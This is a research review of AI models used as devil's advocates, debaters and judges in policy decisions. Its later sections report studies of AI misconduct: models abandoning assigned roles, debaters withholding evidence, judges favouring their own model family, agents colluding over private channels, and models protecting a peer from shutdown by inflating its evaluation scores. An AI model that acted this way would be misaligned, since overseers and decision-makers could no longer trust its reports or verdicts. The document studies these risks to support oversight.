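*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) compared real and assigned disagreement among 201 employees and managers. In some three-person groups, everyone preferred the same option, and in others one person disagreed with the other two. Some groups also used a devil's advocate. Real disagreement did more than the devil's advocate to stop groups from looking mainly for information that supported their preferred option. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) found that the tendency to keep investing in a losing option weakened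 in groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate. An assigned devil's advocate may therefore help a sincere dissenter, even if it can't replace one.

### AI devil's advocates in human groups

People may play devil's advocate badly because they fear annoying their colleagues, a problem AI models don't have. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5, now a very old model, play this role. Their 350 participants, in 120 groups, predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each group also saw predictions from a separate program, which was wrong in over 40 percent of the study's cases.

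The researchers tested four versions of the devil's advocate. It challenged either the program's prediction or the group's majority opinion, and it either posted three short criticisms at the start or took part in the whole discussion. Only the version that challenged the program's prediction throughout the discussion significantly improved accuracy, by 0.135 standard deviations, or about 7 percentage points if groups were otherwise right 60 percent of the time. This is weak evidence, because the result only just reached statistical significance and was one of four tested. Challenging the majority, as a traditional devil's advocate does, had no detectable effect on accuracy. People in the most accurate condition gave the lowest ratings to their own performance and teamwork, so a legislator's impression of whether a debate helped may be unreliable.

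A more recent trial found a much larger benefit. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), 138 groups of three chose among job candidates. Each member had some information that the others lacked, so the group had to pool it to identify the best candidate. An AI facilitator that didn't know the answer summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members to speak and played devil's advocate. The share of groups that agreed on the right candidate rose from 32.6 to 56.5 percent. Encouraging quiet members could explain much of this gain, because the groups' main difficulty was that members hadn't shared what they knew.

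An AI that argues against a group can also change who feels able to speak. *Investigating LLM-Powered Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* put one junior member with three senior ones in each of 24 groups. Counterarguments from an AI improved the group atmosphere and members' satisfaction. When the AI also passed on the junior member's objections anonymously, the junior members felt less safe. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), one junior member said the AI made them feel less alone, but another doubted it was worth the effort if the outcome stayed the same.

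None of this shows that an AI opponent improves policy decisions. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) notes that earlier work on AI devil's advocates focused on tasks with verifiable answers.

### Dietrich's political advocates

A model might also abandon its assigned role. Dietrich (2026) tested this in *When Roles Fail* using TRUST, a system that rates political statements. Three models act as advocates, one critical, one balanced and one charitable. Each reads a fact-check of the statement, scores the statement and explains its scores, which include one for factual quality from −2 to +2.

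The test used 30 English and 30 German statements on subjects such as rent control, austerity and immigration. In each role, a model assessed every English statement five times, producing 150 texts. The model Mistral Large then classified each text as critical, balanced or charitable. Gemini 2.5 Flash kept to the critical role in 80 percent of its texts, and GPT-5.2 kept to the balanced role in 89 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept to the charitable role in only 10 percent.

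But the instructions also told the advocates that the fact-check always took precedence. Claude's result is therefore partly a measure of obedience, and Dietrich acknowledges that this rule suppressed the charitable role. A revised prompt told the charitable advocate to admit factual problems but still look for a valid core in the statement. The table shows how Mistral Large classified the charitable advocates' texts on the English statements. (The counts for Claude under the revised prompt follow from the averages that Dietrich reports.)

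| Charitable advocate | Charitable | Balanced | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet, first prompt | 15 | 66 | 69 |
| Claude Sonnet, revised prompt | 58 | 35 | 57 |
| Mistral Large, revised prompt | 96 | 33 | 15 |

Under the revised prompt, Claude was charitable in 39 percent of its texts and Mistral in 67 percent. Dietrich also measures how far an advocate drifts. A critical text counts as −1, a balanced one as 0 and a charitable one as +1, and the drift is the average difference between the text's number and the assigned role's number. For Claude under the revised prompt, this is

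(35 × (−1) + 57 × (−2)) / 150 = −0.99.

The measure is −0.44 for Mistral. It is useful because a debater that changes sides does more damage than one that becomes neutral. If the model assigned to defend smaller classes starts attacking them, the legislator hears two attacks and no defence.

### What the role test can establish

When Claude itself had scored a statement as selectively distorted (−1 for factual quality), none of the texts it wrote under the revised prompt (71 or 75, depending on the table in the paper) was charitable. When it gave a positive score, every text was charitable. Dietrich concludes that when the facts contradict a statement beyond a certain point, a model cannot keep the charitable role, whatever the prompt.

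That conclusion is too strong. Claude gave the score and wrote the explanation in the same assessment, and an explanation of a low score will naturally sound critical. Dietrich also compared only two prompts, and Mistral stayed charitable in 31 percent of the texts that it scored −1.

The critical advocate's failures matter more for finding blind spots. In a separate test, Gemini kept to the critical role in all 22 texts about the statements it scored lowest and in 78 percent of texts about statements it scored −1, but in none of the 54 texts about statements it scored positively. An attacker that behaved this way in a tournament would not point out faults in a memo it rated positively.

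Dietrich argues that the charitable role is harder to keep than the critical one, because Gemini, as the critic, still kept its role 78 percent of the time at a score of −1. But at that score the facts count against the statement, which helps the critic. The fair test of a critic is a statement that the facts support, and Gemini abandoned its role on those every time, just as Claude abandoned the charitable role on statements that the facts counted against.

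Mistral did better than Claude in both languages and with both fact-checking services that Dietrich tried, by 15 to 36 points, but the comparison needs some care. Mistral Large classified its own texts, and the study reports no human labels to check those classifications against. Mistral also scored the English statements more generously than Claude did. If it had given the same scores as Claude and stayed charitable as often at each score as it actually did, its rate would have been about 54 percent instead of 67. That is still clearly better than Claude's 39 percent, and generous scoring was arguably part of the charitable role.

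The 150 texts are also much weaker evidence than texts on 150 different statements would be, because they cover only 30 statements and five assessments of one statement tend to come out alike. One author wrote the paper and tested a single system.

On the ideologically charged English statements, Claude was charitable only 18 percent of the time, compared with about half the time on the others. All ten charged statements took positions more common on the American right, such as support for broad tariffs and voter ID laws. The test therefore can't show whether Claude is less charitable to charged statements in general or mainly to those from one side. In earlier research, simulated partisans drifted towards the underlying model's politics, so organisers should check whether their debaters defend left-wing and right-wing motions equally well.

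The charitable advocate was also more like a lenient examiner than a debater, because it had to score a statement honestly while giving it the benefit of the doubt. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, models told to defend a wrong answer did argue for it. Dietrich's percentages are therefore a poor estimate of how often a tournament debater would drop its side, but they are a good reason to check whether this happens.

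### When a debater won't defend a false claim

Suppose the defender of smaller classes reads in the fact-check that the colleges can't train enough teachers in six years. If it still insists that they can, it gives the legislator false information that she may not have time to check. A model that refuses to do this is more trustworthy than one that will say anything its role requires.

But the fact-check could be wrong, and so could the model. If the attacker finds the memo convincing and gives up its role, the legislator hears an endorsement from the one participant assigned to look for faults. This is most likely when the model fails to notice a problem that the memo also misses. A mistaken opponent can also raise a sound objection. For example, someone who wrongly believes that small classes never help may be the first to ask where the extra teachers will come from.

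The conflict is smaller in a policy debate than in Dietrich's test, because there is usually more than one argument for the action a motion recommends. The defender can admit that there won't be enough teachers and argue that the state should still start with its poorest schools. The organiser should assign the conclusion a debater argues for, but not the facts it asserts. Some motions may have no honest case, and then the debater should tell the organiser instead of quietly changing sides.

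### Choosing and instructing opponents

An organiser could avoid the problem by assigning sides only on questions of value, such as whether younger or older pupils should come first, so that neither debater has to deny a fact. But the tournament would miss factual errors, including the memo's assumption about teacher supply. It's also unclear whether models keep their roles better on value questions. Claude did worst on the ideologically charged statements, and Mistral did best, at 79 percent, on English statements about contested evidence. These results are an imperfect test because many of the charged statements also made factual claims.

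Alternatively, the organiser can ask each debater for the best honest case for its side, followed by a separate statement of which points it doubts. For example, an attacker might write that experienced teachers will probably leave poor schools, but that it doubts test scores will fall. Dietrich's revised prompt was closer to this request, and Claude kept its role more often with it. Stating the doubts may not weaken the case much. In the 2001 experiment, a devil's advocate whose group knew she disagreed with her own argument did no worse than one whose opinion was unknown. The statement would also help with the 1973 managers' complaint that a policymaker can't tell which of an advocate's points to take seriously.

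Having the opponent write a longer case might also help. In *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth told Behavioral Scientist about investors at one firm who choose a stock, spend several days writing about why the choice is wrong, and then have to answer questions about what they wrote. She considers this close to real dissent. One firm's practice doesn't show that the method works, but a model can write such a memo in minutes.

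The human evidence best supports choosing models that already disagree with the motion. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* also supports this. The organiser would ask each model for its recommendation in several separate conversations, then assign a model that consistently opposes the motion to argue against it. Sincere opponents may be hard to find. Monolith's three models often favoured the same option, and if every available model supports the class-size memo, none can attack it sincerely.

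Giving the debaters different information might create some disagreement. Business Standard recommends giving roles to experts with different knowledge instead of appointing artificial dissenters. With models, the organiser could give the attacker the districts' hiring records and the defender the results of Project STAR, then let each see the other's documents before the final speeches. This is worth trying, although the evidence for it is about people rather than models.

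An organiser can use models that disagree, if she can find them, and ask every debater to state its doubts. Restricting the debate to values leaves out too much. She should also have a model from another family check whether each speech argues its assigned side, and read a sample herself. If several attackers abandon their side on the same motion, the memo may be sound, or the models may share the opinion that the tournament was supposed to test.

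## How well people and AI models judge contested debates

A legislator who reads a debate about class sizes may already have promised voters smaller classes. Judges in most debate experiments had no such stake in the answer, because few people feel strongly about a programming problem or a story they have never read.

### Judges who start with an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested judges who already had opinions about COVID-19 and climate change. For the COVID-19 part, the researchers surveyed 650 people in the United States and selected 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. Participants judged whether claims were true, such as the claim that hydroxychloroquine reliably helps hospital patients, and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then spent three rounds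 with AI advisers, commenting after each round, and judged each claim again. The advisers were either one copy of GPT-4o arguing for an answer the researchers had assigned (consultancy) or two copies arguing opposite sides (debate). The advisers could cite articles from a file that contained both misinformation and reliable reporting.

Judges were right more often after debates than after consultancies, by 4 to 10 percentage points across the two topics. On COVID-19, people with mainstream views gained 15.2 points and sceptics gained 4.7. The difference between the groups could be due to chance, so it does not establish that debate works better on people who already accept the scientific consensus.

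One of the debates shows how an opponent can help. A debater defending the false claim that blood pressure drugs make COVID-19 worse argued that the drugs might let the virus into cells more easily. Its opponent cited studies of patients that had found no such harm. When the judge asked for similar evidence, the first debater admitted that there was little. A judge who had heard only the first debater might have been worried by the mechanism, which sounds plausible.

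Debate also improved people's sense of how reliable their own verdicts were, as measured by the Brier score. This is the average squared gap between a judge's confidence in a verdict and the outcome, which is 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better, and someone who always reports 50 percent confidence scores 0.25. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. The improvement from debate is still modest, because judges were right about 70 percent of the time after debates, and reporting 70 percent confidence every time would have scored about 0.21.

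The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the researchers ran the consultancies and then invited 51 of the 68 people back for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better, more practised judges, although AI judges, which were not selected this way, also did better with debate. Second, the adviser was assigned an answer, which made consultancy easier to beat, as in Khan and colleagues' experiment.

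Giving both sides equal time could also mislead a judge about how much support each side has. Skeptical Science, a website about climate research, describes a study in which readers were told how many experts held each view and also saw comments from scientists on both sides. The comments made it harder for readers to tell the majority view from the minority one. The climate debates in the 2025 experiment evidently didn't confuse judges enough to make them do worse, but those judges only had to say whether a claim was true. If nearly all education researchers agree on some point about class sizes, the organiser should say so at the top of the file, so that the legislator doesn't have to infer it from two equally confident speeches.

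### AI judges with human personas

The same researchers then replaced the people with AI judges. They gave GPT-4o each human participant's age, politics, education and COVID-19 beliefs, and compared these judges with AI judges that had no persona.

| Judge of COVID-19 debates | Correct |
|---|---|
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 69.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no persona | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o with a persona unknown to the debaters | 77.3% |
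| GPT-4o with a persona known to the debaters | 78.5% |

Personas raised GPT-4o's accuracy by about 8 points, even though half of them came with false beliefs about the subject. They did not make GPT-4o better at imitating the participants and, if anything, made it worse. Better imitation could have let a legislature try out a debate on simulated voters. After debates, GPT-4o gave the same verdict as the matching person 67.9 percent of the time without a persona and 66.1 percent with one. Two unrelated judges who were right 70.1 and 78.5 percent of the time would agree on about 61 percent of claims by chance.

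AI judges can also be misled by a debater who widens the meaning of a claim. One debate was about the claim that most coronaviruses spread mainly in winter, which the answer key marks as true. The debater attacking it cited the viruses that cause COVID-19 and MERS, and the many coronaviruses that infect animals. Its opponent replied that the claim was about human viruses, but the judge, an AI model without a persona, changed its verdict to false. In a class-size debate, an attacker could similarly widen a motion about kindergarten to third grade by arguing as if it covered high schools.

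### How deferring to a model can look like good judging

Suppose a legislator has to answer 100 questions with four options each. She knows 40 of the answers and guesses the rest, so she gets about 55 right. A model gets 70 right. If she answers the 40 she knows and copies the model on the other 60, she should get 40 + 42 = 82, provided the model is equally good on both groups of questions. That is better than either score alone, but she hasn't noticed any of the model's 18 mistakes on the other 60. On harder questions, where she knows none of the answers, copying the model gives her the same score as the model.

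Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, suspected that people had deferred to the chatbot in an influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues. In that experiment, people talking to a chatbot answered exam questions better than either people or the chatbot alone. When Recchia and colleagues examined the transcripts, they found that people who ended with a right answer had taken fewer turns, 4.5 on average compared with 5.6, and that accuracy was highest when people asked the chatbot nothing. People may have asked more about harder questions, so the transcripts don't prove that they deferred, but the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that careful questioning produced the gain.

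Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers in Britain to check GPT-4's answers to 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They told participants that the answers were usually but not always right. Participants gave a probability before seeing the answer, after seeing it, and again after researching it online for about 20 minutes. Half also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check that particular answer.

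The extra questions didn't improve accuracy. Participants who had them got 73 percent of the answers right, and those without them got 74 percent. GPT-4 got 75 percent right, so a participant who accepted all of GPT-4's answers without reading them would have done slightly better than either group and saved about 16 hours of research.

Doing research made people more confident even in wrong answers. Their confidence in right answers rose more, so the research did give them some useful information. But many treated a failure to find contrary evidence as confirmation. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be right. Experts thought only 39 percent of GPT-4's research questions would have pointed a non-expert towards its mistakes, so participants often had unhelpful questions to work from as well as too little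 time.

This was not a test of a full debate, and Recchia and colleagues say that their results reveal little about stronger methods. In a smaller preliminary experiment, people who also saw a one-turn debate did about as well as the model alone, and people who only chatted with it did worse. Their more useful contribution is a baseline that is harder to beat, called open consultancy, in which the adviser argues for the answer it judges correct. They knew of no published test in which human judges using any of these stronger methods had beaten open consultancy with a leading model. Elasky and colleagues' AI judges did beat a similar baseline on code and logic, but the equivalent test with human judges and policy questions has yet to be done.

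The experiment also suggests an easy precaution. If the legislator has already read the model's memo recommending smaller classes, she may read the debate looking for reasons to agree. An organiser could give her the motion and the debate first, ask for her view, and only then show her the memo's recommendation.

### What AI judges reward

An AI judge can read hundreds of debates overnight, far more than any legislator will read. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) tested how closely 23 AI judges match people. The study used 631 opening speeches of about 600 words each, on motions such as banning anonymous posts online. Human experts had given 152 of the speeches, and older computer systems had produced the rest. Fifteen people had rated each speech from 1 to 5 on whether it was a good opening speech for its side.

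Some AI judges agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with one another. The larger models generally ranked the speeches much as people did but marked more harshly. Qwen2.5-72B gave the human experts' speeches about 4 out of 5, as people did, but gave speeches by GPT-2, an early language model, about 1.5, almost two points below the human ratings. An organiser can ignore the harsher marking if she only wants to know which speech was better, but it matters more if she discards every objection that scores below 3, because one judge might discard many that another would keep.

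Other research cited by Sternlicht and colleagues has found that AI judges favour longer responses, responses in a particular place in the order presented, and their own writing. In a policy review, each of these biases could determine which objections the legislator sees.

Speech length is the simplest source of bias to control. A word limit stops debaters from winning by writing more, but it leaves less room for objections. The organiser could instead have another model split each speech into separate objections of similar length before the judge reads it. To test whether a judge favours longer speeches, the organiser could also pad one side's speech with sentences that add nothing and check whether the verdict changes.

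*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) offers a strict remedy for position bias. It gave 14 models 502 questions with two options each, and found that swapping the order of the options changed many models' answers. It therefore asked every question in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if the model was right both times. A model that always picks the first option is right half the time on average, but scores zero under this rule. One that picks at random scores 25 percent on average. An organiser without an answer key can treat any verdict that changes with the order as a tie. Because speeches in a debate reply to one another, the organiser has to run the debate again with the other side opening, rather than reverse the order of the existing speeches.

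A judge's preference for its own writing is harder to remove. Sternlicht and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write speeches, and five strong AI judges rated them above the human experts' speeches. Two of the judges were also OpenAI models, but the others came from Anthropic, Meta and Alibaba, so a preference for their own company's text can't fully explain the result. The speeches may have been better, or all five judges may favour the way language models write. The original human ratings can't settle this because they cover only the older speeches. Using a judge from another developer is sensible but not enough, since judges also favour models that make similar mistakes. The organiser should have people rate a sample of speeches from each model family and check whether the AI judge rates any one family's speeches higher than they do.

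### Choosing between proposals with no answer key

A good opening speech can argue for a bad policy. The closest test of whether models can tell which of two plans is better is in *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which used proposals for AI safety research. As with policy memos, nobody can look up which proposal is best.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each group of proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then compared each researcher's preferences with those of the other pair, whom that researcher had not talked to. Estimated agreement was 53 percent before the discussions and 68 percent after them, when counting only preferences that the researchers felt strongly confident about. Researchers giving in to their discussion partners can't easily explain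 the rise, because the comparison was with the other pair, but the confidence filter may explain part of it. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others came from misreading the proposal.

The final benchmark kept 92 pairs of proposals with scores at least two points apart. Estimated human agreement on these was 77 percent. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' preference on 60 percent. The margin of error was about 10 points either way, so even the best model may have been close to guessing. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both are among the best on general tests of AI agents. General ability doesn't seem to guarantee this kind of judgement, though 92 pairs are too few to rank the models reliably.

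These results may mean that the models have poor judgement, or only that they disagree with the experts. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that the judges had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The models also did better at comparing proposals that answered different questions. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69 percent of 74 such pairs. When both proposals answered the same question, the models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each one answered it.

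It would be better to score the models by how well the proposals worked out, but those results rarely arrive in time for policy judges. A class-size law, for example, takes years to affect reading scores, and other things change in the meantime. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) point to a more practical test. They collected 1,099 real research proposals and used reviewers' comments to label how sound the methods were, so a model can be tested on whether it spots a flawed plan before anyone spends money on it. Old policy memos with their official evaluations could serve the same purpose, if the models haven't already learned how the policies turned out.

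### Persuading a judge and informing one

A debater can persuade a judge to take its side without helping her tell what is true. Win rates measure only persuasion. To also measure how well a debater informs the judge, an organiser needs to include some questions with known answers and record how often each debater wins when its side is right and when it is wrong.

| Debater | Wins when right | Wins when wrong | Wins overall | Judge correct |
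|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| B | 75% | 25% | 50% | 75% |

Debater A would rank far above B in a tournament, but when A argues the wrong side, the judge is right only 40 percent of the time. Across both sides, she is right in 60 percent of A's debates, compared with 75 percent of B's. Skill at persuading a judge and skill at helping her reach the right answer don't always conflict. Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, although in their experiment a program checked the debaters' quotations.

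The direction in which judges change their minds also matters. If 20 judges move from a wrong answer to the right one and 15 move the other way, the debate has persuaded 35 judges but added only five correct verdicts. Similarly, an increase in confidence is welcome only if it is larger for right answers than for wrong ones. A Brier score that gets worse, as it did in the COVID-19 consultancies, suggests that people have become more confident without becoming better informed.

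How an argument sounds is a poor guide to whether it is right. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, the advisers' instructions put winning ahead of complete honesty, but the advisers rarely told emotional stories or tried to build rapport, and mostly cited conflicting evidence. Two AI models found this tactic in 52 to 56 percent of consultancies in which the adviser was right and 43 to 48 percent of those in which it was wrong. A legislator who trusts speeches full of evidence would therefore trust many that are wrong.

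### Who should judge, and what to ask for

The legislator should make the final decision herself, because the choice between smaller classes and higher pay for teachers depends partly on values, and voters can hold her responsible for it. The evidence so far doesn't justify asking an AI judge which policy the state should adopt. AI judges are more useful earlier, when they can remove duplicate objections, find where the defender replied, and check sums and quotations. At least two staff members should then write separate assessments of the remaining objections and discuss them, as in *TASTE*, since this can catch simple misreadings.

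Asking for a winner wastes most of this work. A list of checked objections keeps it, and the legislator can act on a single item without accepting the attacker's whole case. An invented list for the class-size memo might begin like this:

| Objection | What staff checked | Result | If true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The budget covers too few teachers | Redid the sum | Confirmed | Raise the budget or phase in the change |
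| Experienced teachers will leave poor schools | Transfer records after California's 1996 law | Supported | Pay them to stay |
| The colleges can't train enough teachers | Asked the colleges, but half haven't replied | Unknown | Start with fewer schools |
| Most parents oppose the change | Read the survey that the attacker cited | False | – |

The third row needs particular care. Participants in Recchia and colleagues' study tended to treat "I found nothing against it" as "it is true", and a busy staff member could easily do the same with an unresolved objection. The list should therefore have a separate entry for "unknown", noting what information would settle the question and who could supply it.

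## Whether debaters and judges might collude

The staff's list of objections can only contain points that somebody raised. Suppose the models debate a proposal for smaller classes, the attacker never mentions that experienced teachers will leave poor schools, and the judge rules for the proposal. The models may all have overlooked the problem, the judge may have been lenient with the defender, or the attacker may have left the objection out on purpose.

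No known study documents collusion in a policy debate tournament, so the risk has to be judged from the debaters' incentives and from experiments on quizzes, panels of judges and teamwork.

### One transcript, three explanations

Collusion, favouritism and convergence can all produce a polite debate with a predictable verdict, but an organiser can run tests to tell them apart. Models collude when they coordinate, openly or tacitly, against the purpose of the contest. A model shows favouritism when it treats another's work more leniently because of who wrote it or how familiar it looks. Models converge when they arrive at the same arguments or framing without intending to coordinate.

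| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Convergence | Ask the attacker, outside the debate, to list the memo's faults | It misses the fault there too |
| Favouritism | Show the same transcript to judges from several families | The judge from the winner's family supports the winner more than the others do |
| Collusion | Run the attacker against several opponents on faults it is known to find | It repeatedly drops them against one opponent, or on one kind of motion, and both debaters gain |

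The last test needs many debates, since in any one debate an attacker may leave out a fault because it ran out of words or had a stronger point to make.

Debaters who end up agreeing have not necessarily colluded. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, studied copies of one model debating multiple-choice questions. Keeping the copies' first vote would have prevented 251 cases in which debate turned a correct majority wrong, but it would also have lost 804 in which debate turned a wrong majority correct. An organiser who threw out every debate that ended in agreement would probably lose many in which a debater had conceded a good point.

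### When both debaters gain by holding back

Ratings are zero-sum, so in the formal model in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019), each debater opposes any shift in the judge's belief that the other welcomes. That may not hold if both debaters care about the verdict.

Suppose debaters X and Y would both prefer that the judge reject the motion "The government should license the most powerful AI models". They are equally skilled and debate the motion twice, swapping sides. A win adds one rating point and a loss subtracts one. The debater defending the motion wins half the time if it argues fully, but only 20 percent of the time if it withholds its best evidence. The invented payoffs below show X's average gain first, then Y's, compared with both arguing fully.

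| What the defenders do | Rating only | Rating, plus 1 point to each debater per rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Both argue fully | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Only X holds back | −0.6, +0.6 | −0.3, +0.9 |
| Only Y holds back | +0.6, −0.6 | +0.9, −0.3 |
| Both hold back | 0, 0 | +0.6, +0.6 |

If only the rating matters, the two gains in each row add up to zero, so the debaters can't both benefit, but in the right-hand column they can. Each one loses more often as defender but wins more often as attacker, so their ratings stay level while the judge rejects the motion more often. Only the results by side would show the problem, and a weak motion would produce the same results.

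The arrangement is fragile, because each debater does better by arguing fully, whatever the other does. They would need a reason to trust each other, such as an expectation of meeting again. But if a rejection is worth more to a debater than the 2-point difference between winning and losing a debate, it will hold back even against an opponent that argues fully. The debaters don't need to coordinate in that case, so keeping them apart would not help.

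Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that many different arguments may win equally well, so a debater can also pursue a second aim without losing. An attacker could defeat the licensing motion by showing that this scheme is badly drafted, or by persuading the legislator that nobody can regulate AI at all. The verdict would be the same, but she would vote differently on the next bill depending on which argument had persuaded her. The result is theoretical and doesn't show that current models do this.

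It is uncertain whether models care about such verdicts. The closest evidence is *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, in which all eight models tested acted to protect another model from being shut down without being told to. Dietrich (2026), in *From Safety Risk to Design Principle*, reports that some of them inflated the other model's evaluation scores, while Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused the task. Open refusal is a much smaller problem for a tournament than inflated scores, because the organiser can see it and find another debater.

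These experiments involved a direct threat to another model, unlike a debate about class sizes. A debate about shutting down AI systems comes closer to those conditions, as would a tournament whose organiser tells the debaters that she will retire the lowest-ranked model. Organisers therefore have a good reason not to tell debaters this.

### One model in every seat

The cheapest tournament uses one model for both debaters and the judge. Ratings then give the model no reason to argue hard, because any points one copy wins are lost by another. If copies tend to make the same choice in the same situation, they can coordinate without exchanging messages. Only the first and last rows of the table are then likely, and a model that cares at all about the verdict will favour the last.

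A judge that prefers its own text has no obvious reason to favour one debater when both are copies of it. It does share their opinions, though, and *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) suggests how much that can matter. Five models judged pairs of answers to questions about long texts, and in the cases of interest the judge had written the wrong answer itself. Replacing two words in that answer with synonyms made the judges less likely to choose it. Mahbub and Feng then had each judge paraphrase the competitor's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. The preference grew, although they had expected it to shrink further. Without a difference in style to guide them, the judges seem to have chosen the answer they agreed with.

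A mistake shared by the judge and both debaters is convergence, and it seems a more likely problem here than collusion.

Favouritism matters more when only one of the debaters is the same model as the judge. Dietrich warns that an operator might set up a system this way to save money.

### How large favouritism is

A judge that often picks answers from its own model family may be biased, or those answers may be better. To separate these explanations, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, kept the answers fixed and changed the judge. They used four model families and general chat requests, and no judge judged its own answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0 percent support, compared with 54.4 percent from the other judges. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7 percent, compared with 42.1 percent from the others.

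Each judge favoured its own family by 7.6 points. The Yi judge would have seemed impartial from its verdicts alone, because it supported Yi's answers about as much as everyone else's. Across the four families, the favouritism ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points. Changing the make-up of a panel balanced between families altered 18.5 percent of the pairwise results.

Judges found text from their own model family easier to predict, and adjusting for this reduced the measured effect of family by 61 percent. Judges may simply rate familiar text higher, so the effect does not require loyalty between models.

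The models in that study are old, but a newer study found a similar result. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), judges ranked eight answers to medical questions without seeing who had written them. On average, they placed their own family's two answers 1.27 places closer to first than other judges did. That average includes answers by the judge itself, so part of the difference is a preference for its own text. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) found that judges scoring debate replies agreed strongly with one another, and that model family partly explained this agreement.

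Some published figures for self-preference are probably too high. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrected the baseline used to measure it on maths problems, and the figure for one Qwen model fell from 46.6 to 18.9 percent. A small Llama model no longer showed any self-preference after the correction.

### Whether hiding names helps

Hiding who gave each answer can greatly affect how models revise their answers. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, labelled each answer as the model's own or a peer's. On medical questions where the two disagreed, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model switched to the peer's answer 80 percent of the time and kept its own 19 percent of the time. Without the labels, the figures were 51 and 49 percent. Removing the labels also made the model much less likely to abandon a right answer, but only slightly less likely to correct a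 wrong one.

The evidence from political statements is weaker. Dietrich (2026), in *Peer Identity Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Evaluation*, also used TRUST. TRUST's three advocates each scored a political statement from −2 to +2, then could read one another's scores and reasons and revise their own. The table shows how far they moved, on average, towards the others' scores.

| Advocates | Names shown | Names hidden throughout |
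|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Claude | 0.239 | 0.208 |
| Three copies of Gemini | 0.469 | 0.432 |
| Three copies of GPT-5.2 | 0.653 | 0.566 |
| One of each | 0.391 | 0.422 |

Hiding names slightly reduced the movement among copies and slightly increased it in the mixed panel, but none of the differences was statistically significant. When Dietrich hid the names during revision but left them visible in the fact-check the advocates had read first, almost nothing changed. Most of the movement remained even with every name hidden, so the advocates were probably responding mainly to what the others had written.

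The three copies of Claude moved less than the mixed panel did, so the data don't support Dietrich's conclusion that mixed panels resist this bias better. He also counts the mixed panel's higher rate of consensus in its favour, but an organiser looking for blind spots may not want the advocates to agree. A fixed formula combined the scores, so the test can't show whether an AI judge would favour models whose names it recognised.

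Writing style can still reveal which model wrote a text. In his analysis of the risks, Dietrich assumed that short texts written in an assigned role would reveal little about which model wrote them. In his later study of advocates' roles, he noticed that GPT-5.2 kept using the phrase "not verifiable as stated" and that Gemini models sometimes introduced themselves as Google's. He did not test whether another model could identify the writers, although he had earlier proposed simply asking one.

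He suggests paraphrasing the texts, but in Mahbub and Feng's experiment the bias got worse when the judge did the paraphrasing. A model outside the tournament could rewrite both speeches instead, though it might change an argument or alter a quotation. Hiding names takes almost no effort, so an organiser might as well do it, but she should also compare judges from different model families on the same transcripts.

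### What the Colosseum audit measured

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) looks for collusion in teams of AI agents with a shared goal, such as scheduling meetings, assigning software jobs or transferring hospital patients. Its main test compares the results of teams in which two agents can message each other privately with those of teams that have only a public channel.

The first measure of collusion uses regret, the gap between the reward an agent received and the most it could have received by choosing differently. A pair's advantage is how far its average regret falls below the average for the rest of the team. If the pair averages 2 points and the rest of the team averages 5, the pair has an advantage of 3. For the second measure, GPT-5.4 read the messages and scored them for collusion from 0 to 5.

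| Instructions to the pair | Models whose pair gained an advantage | Models whose messages looked more collusive |
|---|---|---|
| Only the team's goal | 11 of 19 (58%) | 2 of 19 (11%) |
| Maximise their own joint reward | 15 of 19 (79%) | 15 of 19 (79%) |

The gap in the first row is partly due to the thresholds. Any rise in the pair's advantage counted, but the message score had to rise by at least one point. If the private channel had made no difference, about half the models would still have shown some rise in advantage by chance, and 11 or more of the 19 would have done so about a third of the time. The count of 11 is therefore weak evidence of collusion on its own. Chance would produce a count of 15 or more only about 1 percent of the time.

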